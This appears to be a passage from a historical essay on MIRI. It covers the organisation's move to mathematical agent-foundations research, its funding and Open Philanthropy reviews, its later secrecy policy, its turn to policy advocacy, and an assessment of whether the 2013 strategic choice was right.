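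Researchers have mostly reformulated the Löbian obstacle and have moved away from agents that rely only on proofs. LessWrong's page on tiling now lists attempts to use logical inductors, agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually improve them. Demski, who joined MIRI after attending its 2013 workshops, has done much of the recent work. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he treats tiling as part of the wider question of when one intelligence can trust another.

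This approach produced a new theorem by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski drafted their paper, "Understanding Trust", in 2024, and Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors after joining a project he ran in spring 2025. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected value has no reason to modify itself. That is close to the decision rule Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were missing, but one condition is that the agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs (logical omniscience), which no real agent does.

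*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 note, examines the case where the agent can predict its future choices only approximately. The error carries over to the final result without growing, so an agent that is slightly wrong about its future choices can gain only slightly by modifying itself. The problem disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, whatever modification it is considering, and the note does not show that it will.

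There is still occasional work on the version with proofs. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, found that an agent can approve its successors by proving that proofs of safety will exist in the future, instead of proving safety itself. The agent therefore does not need the step from "provable" to "true" that Löb's theorem blocks. Someone outside who trusts the axioms can take that step and conclude that the successors are safe. Payor noted that another LessWrong writer had suggested the idea 13 years earlier. It also resembles the reader's proposal under the 2013 walkthrough.

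AI developers also may not need to solve the problem for some time. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post suggested assuming that the top level of an AI's learning algorithm never changes. The rest of the AI could still become very powerful, and it might be easier to show that such an AI would behave well. The commenter thought the obstacle would matter for an AI that rewrites itself completely on the way to superintelligence, but preferred research on AIs whose top level stays fixed.

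Demski's current research starts from people rather than from an AI and its copy. The page *Abram Demski*, from the research training program MATS, describes a project for the program in which one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

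## What the change produced and how the bet on mathematics turned out

Donors gave MIRI more than twice as much in 2015 as they had given the Singularity Institute in 2011, and its net assets grew fivefold. These figures, in thousands of dollars, come from ProPublica:

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | 664 | 1,006 | 1,329 | 1,238 | 1,584 |
| Other income | 282 | 628 | 393 | −110 | 75 |
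| Spending | 956 | 1,314 | 702 | 948 | 1,653 |
| Salaries (part of spending) | 321 | 428 | 301 | 438 | 629 |
| Net assets at year end | 430 | 752 | 1,778 | 2,186 | 2,257 |

At the end of 2015 MIRI could have run for 16 months without any income, compared with less than six months in 2011.

The growth up to 2013 is the better evidence that the repairs worked, because AI risk was still an obscure subject then. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, and the Puerto Rico conference followed in January 2015. But about half of the growth up to 2013 came in 2012, before donors had seen any of the mathematics, so that growth is weak evidence that donors liked the new research. In 2014 donations fell by 7%, even though Timelines records a January gift of $500,000 in cryptocurrency from Jed McCaleb, the creator of Ripple.

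The rise in 2015 is harder to interpret. Soares took over from Muehlhauser that June. A week later, answering questions from effective altruists, he described a "huge wave of interest" in the future of AI and said he had many opportunities that Muehlhauser had not had a year earlier. MIRI would probably have grown that year under almost any competent management. But it had also helped to create this interest by contributing to Bostrom's book and by introducing Tegmark to the subject through the Summit.

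MIRI was slow to add researchers. The Singularity Institute had four research fellows in 2011, though they spent much of their time on other things. In June 2015, two years after choosing mathematics, MIRI had three researchers and expected a fourth in August. Soares said MIRI was short of suitable people more than money. By October 2016 it had seven researchers.

The restructuring had a clearer effect on what MIRI published. Of the 80 expert interviews on its website in July 2017, 75 were from 2013 and 2014. MIRI stopped prioritizing interviews in mid-2014 because they seemed to be yielding less and less. Most of its 2013 papers were about strategy, but the best results it could offer a funder in 2016 were all mathematical.

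### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

That funder was Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to become an analyst there, but Nick Beckstead led the grant investigation.

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all part of Agent Foundations, its name for the mathematical program. Each of the four written papers received reviews from two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers. The advisers were Christiano, who had brought the main idea to MIRI's first workshop; Steinhardt and Amodei, who had argued against MIRI's strategy in October 2013; and Christopher Olah of Google Brain. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's program on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

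Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a proof system can reason about itself, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. In its summary of the advisers' discussion, Open Philanthropy compared all the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. The comparison is slightly unfair because MIRI had submitted only a selection of its work, weighted towards that of newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request.

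The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It was unsure of its judgment, since MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess the results. It also wanted more researchers and more varied approaches in the field, and it credited MIRI with describing, as early as 2001, the problem of giving an AI the right values. Part of the money was thanks for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

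MIRI (2016) called most of the criticisms reasonable but defended two papers that the reviewers had thought unimportant. Both had led directly to logical induction, the fifth result, which was still unpublished and which only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed. MIRI had also predicted beforehand that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the review was a poor test of MIRI's progress, and donors had little besides MIRI's own opinion to judge it by.

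### Dewey's estimate and the larger grants

Dewey published his own assessment in July 2017. He thought MIRI's mathematical research was meant to produce a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and make decisions. The best argument he could construct for it was that people may be unable to correct a sufficiently powerful AI, that designers without such an account will probably make many mistakes, and that even a small mistake could be catastrophic. He found this argument fairly appealing because basic science had often proved useful in ways nobody could predict.

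He had three main doubts. He knew of no case in which a complete theoretical description had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, though two accomplished researchers had told him they drew inspiration from such a description. Few AI researchers had come to advocate the work. He also thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

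Dewey considered whether prejudice against MIRI could explain AI researchers' lack of interest, the basis of his second doubt. Philosophers had mostly ignored MIRI's decision theory, though a few who had studied it closely thought it an important advance. But AI researchers had taken up some of MIRI's other topics, so he concluded that their lack of interest in this one counted against it.

Dewey estimated that a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if researchers did little other safety work, and about a 10% chance if they did a reasonable amount. He still wanted the work to continue, since hardly anyone else would do it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size for the job.

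Soares replied that early design decisions can be hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security flaws decades later.

AI companies now use human demonstrations and feedback to train their models, which is closer to Dewey's preferred approach than to MIRI's, and they make no comparable use of MIRI's theory. This supports his view of which research would apply to real systems, but it does not prove that such training will remain safe as models become more capable.

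In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives the main reason as a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants for AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical, but it had become more confident that the research had at least some chance of being extremely valuable.

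An outside critic had bet Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favorable than the first. Shulman won, and the money went to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy lists a further grant of $2,652,500 in February 2019, and it gave $7,703,750 in 2020, partly with another donor's money. (Timelines has a lower figure for 2019, but the funder's own record is more reliable.) The four grants totaled about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy provided more than half of MIRI's donations in 2020, so MIRI still depended heavily on a few large donors, as it had in 2011.

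### Research in private

In June 2015 Soares set a demanding goal for the mathematics when he said he would like to have "fully naturalized AIXI" in five years. AIXI is an equation, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that defines an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. In this definition, the agent is outside the world it acts on. Soares wanted a version for an agent that is part of the world and has to reason about itself. He said that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

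By October 2016 he counted logical induction as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five big problems. That summer MIRI had also begun a second program, led by Taylor, on the safety of machine learning. A year later it announced that it would put little work into this program, because Taylor and LaVictoire had left and Critch was on leave. All three had first visited MIRI for the April 2013 workshop, and they were half of the researchers it had recruited from that year's visitors.

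*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) reports that MIRI was starting to explore new directions while continuing with Agent Foundations. A year later, *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the new work in general terms. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which reduces a network's errors through a very large number of small adjustments. The trained networks work, but people find it hard to see how. MIRI hoped to find an equally general method whose products people could understand and direct, and it was writing software to test its ideas. Good engineers could help with this work, which had not been true of the earlier mathematics.

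Soares gave no technical details, because MIRI had decided to keep most new results to itself unless it had a specific reason to release them. He feared that insights meant for safety might also make AI more capable, and he thought it was hard to tell in advance which ones would. His example of an idea that would be harmless to publish was interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. His other example was probability theory, which researchers relied on to develop modern machine learning, even though it seems just as harmless.

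MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they avoided lines of thought that might be dangerous to publish, and that they thought more freely when they had agreed to share nothing.

Under the policy, MIRI gave up much of what had made mathematics attractive in 2013, when it wanted clearly stated problems that outsiders could work on. It now told outsiders very little. Soares expected it to become harder to recruit researchers, get criticism and persuade donors. He accepted these drawbacks partly because MIRI had more money than before and other groups were doing the outreach.

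Donations to the winter fundraisers fell from $2.5 million in 2017 to $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. MIRI thought the possible causes included its secrecy, lower cryptocurrency prices and a change in US tax law. With Open Philanthropy's support, MIRI kept expanding, and its yearly spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the new work had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. They had also been moving too slowly for the time they thought remained. Some staff left. MIRI told supporters in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was looking for "new angles of attack".

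Soares was describing the private program of 2017. The mathematics MIRI had chosen in 2013 continued on a smaller scale, and it included MIRI's favorite public work of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is about reasoning when none of an agent's hypotheses is exactly right. Neither was the complete theory Soares had hoped to have by then. The failure of the private program is also relevant to the older one, because Soares had presented it in 2018 as an attack on the same problem from different angles.

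### Policy and communication first

A lack of money did not force the next change. In May 2021 MIRI announced two cryptocurrency gifts, one worth $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and one worth $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The first was twice the size of Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI.

MIRI's leaders spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and explaining their pessimism to other researchers. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which describes many ways very capable AI could cause disaster.

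In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy would be its first priority, with public communication to support it, and that research would probably be its third. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, said the organization had changed course during 2023. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better. Failing that, it wanted them at least to prepare the legal and technical means to stop AI development later.

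MIRI had become less hopeful about research and more hopeful about the public. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and most of its researchers thought human-level AI was less than ten years away. But an article by Yudkowsky had been the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Bourgon had attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader asked the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. Bourgon still considered success very unlikely.

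Lisa Thiergart, who worked on MIRI's research, disagreed. She wrote in the same announcement that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work to support safety standards, and thought influencing scientists and AI companies would be easier than winning major regulation within three years.

MIRI had reversed the order of priorities it set in April 2013, but its new outreach aimed to persuade governments and voters to stop the development of superhuman AI, whereas the Singularity Institute had looked for donors and future researchers. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), an essay it was still revising in December 2025, argues that building superhuman AI this decade would cause an unprecedented catastrophe. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) posted a version on LessWrong in August and told readers that Yudkowsky and Soares's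 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would be out the next month. The book presents the argument at greater length for a general audience.

Little of the mathematical program seems to remain at MIRI. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and Demski were still among its highest-paid employees in 2024, but Garrabrant received $222,834 and Demski $132,111 on top of their regular pay. These payments were far larger than those to other staff and may have been severance. Demski has since continued his work on trust between agents through the MATS program.

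Donors gave MIRI $595,907 in 2024, less than in 2011, while it spent $6.5 million. It had enough left from gifts made in 2021 to continue spending at that rate for more than two years, and it held a fundraiser in 2025. In October 2026 Soares, now its president, was still calling for limits on advanced AI. He believed that AI could cause human extinction within a decade and had not paid into his retirement account for ten years, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026).

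### Whether the 2013 choice was right

Open Philanthropy came closest to calling the bet on mathematics a mistake. In its 2016 review, it judged that the mathematics had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund, though it called this view particularly tentative. Its advisers' warning about deep learning now looks stronger, because AI has advanced mainly through deep learning and developers do not build their systems from MIRI's theories.

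In 2018 Soares conceded that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, but wrote that "they're not supposed to". He argued that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, even in principle, and now somebody could. He called this kind of progress deconfusion. Salamon, who had joined MIRI's board, said that without the idea of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane", but with it she thought MIRI was aiming straight at the critical problem.

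The bet was also fairly cheap. MIRI spent about $5.1 million in total from 2013 to 2016, when open mathematics was its main work, and $19.5 million over the next four years. If Dewey's 10% was roughly right, it was easy to defend spending a few million dollars on research that hardly anyone else would do.

A kinder verdict is that the choice was reasonable in 2013, but AI then advanced too fast. MIRI gave a similar explanation for its 2024 strategy, saying it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In October 2016 Soares thought AI smarter than people could be 15 or 150 years away, and working on basic theory makes far more sense if there may be a century to finish it.

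But MIRI had plenty of warning that its theory might not apply. In 2013 Muehlhauser had expected that the fastest route to human-level AI would probably rely on machine learning. In June 2015 Wei Dai asked Soares what would happen if researchers succeeded by trial and error, making MIRI's work irrelevant, or if MIRI's published ideas helped someone build a dangerous AI. Soares replied that he saw very few ways for things to go well. He reasoned that if AI would end in disaster anyway, research that brought it closer mostly made the same disaster happen sooner, and he was willing to risk that for some chance of success. He preferred having ten years and solid foundations to having twenty years and a system built from improvised fixes.

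Soares therefore knew the work was unlikely to succeed. He was also complaining of slow research progress in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so the speed of AI progress was only part of the problem. He and Yudkowsky have since concluded that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before they attempt to align superhuman AI. If they are right, a few more decades of the same mathematics might not have been enough either.

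Others value MIRI mainly for the people and ideas it passed on. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had inspired or helped a number of useful researchers, and noted that CFAR and SPARC had begun with MIRI's support. Dewey observed that Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley was working on corrigibility, or how to build an AI that accepts correction. Corrigibility includes the off-switch problem, which Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had failed to state precisely. MIRI later helped to state it precisely, and other researchers found it more promising than logical uncertainty or the Löbian obstacle.

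This is the best-supported of the favorable judgments, but the 2013 decision deserves only part of the credit. MIRI had been writing about how to give an AI the right values since 2001, and it had supported CFAR and SPARC before it chose mathematics. When asked in June 2015 to name MIRI's biggest success, Soares chose its part in bringing the long-term safety of AI to the world's attention. Much of that success came from writing, conferences and personal introductions before 2013.
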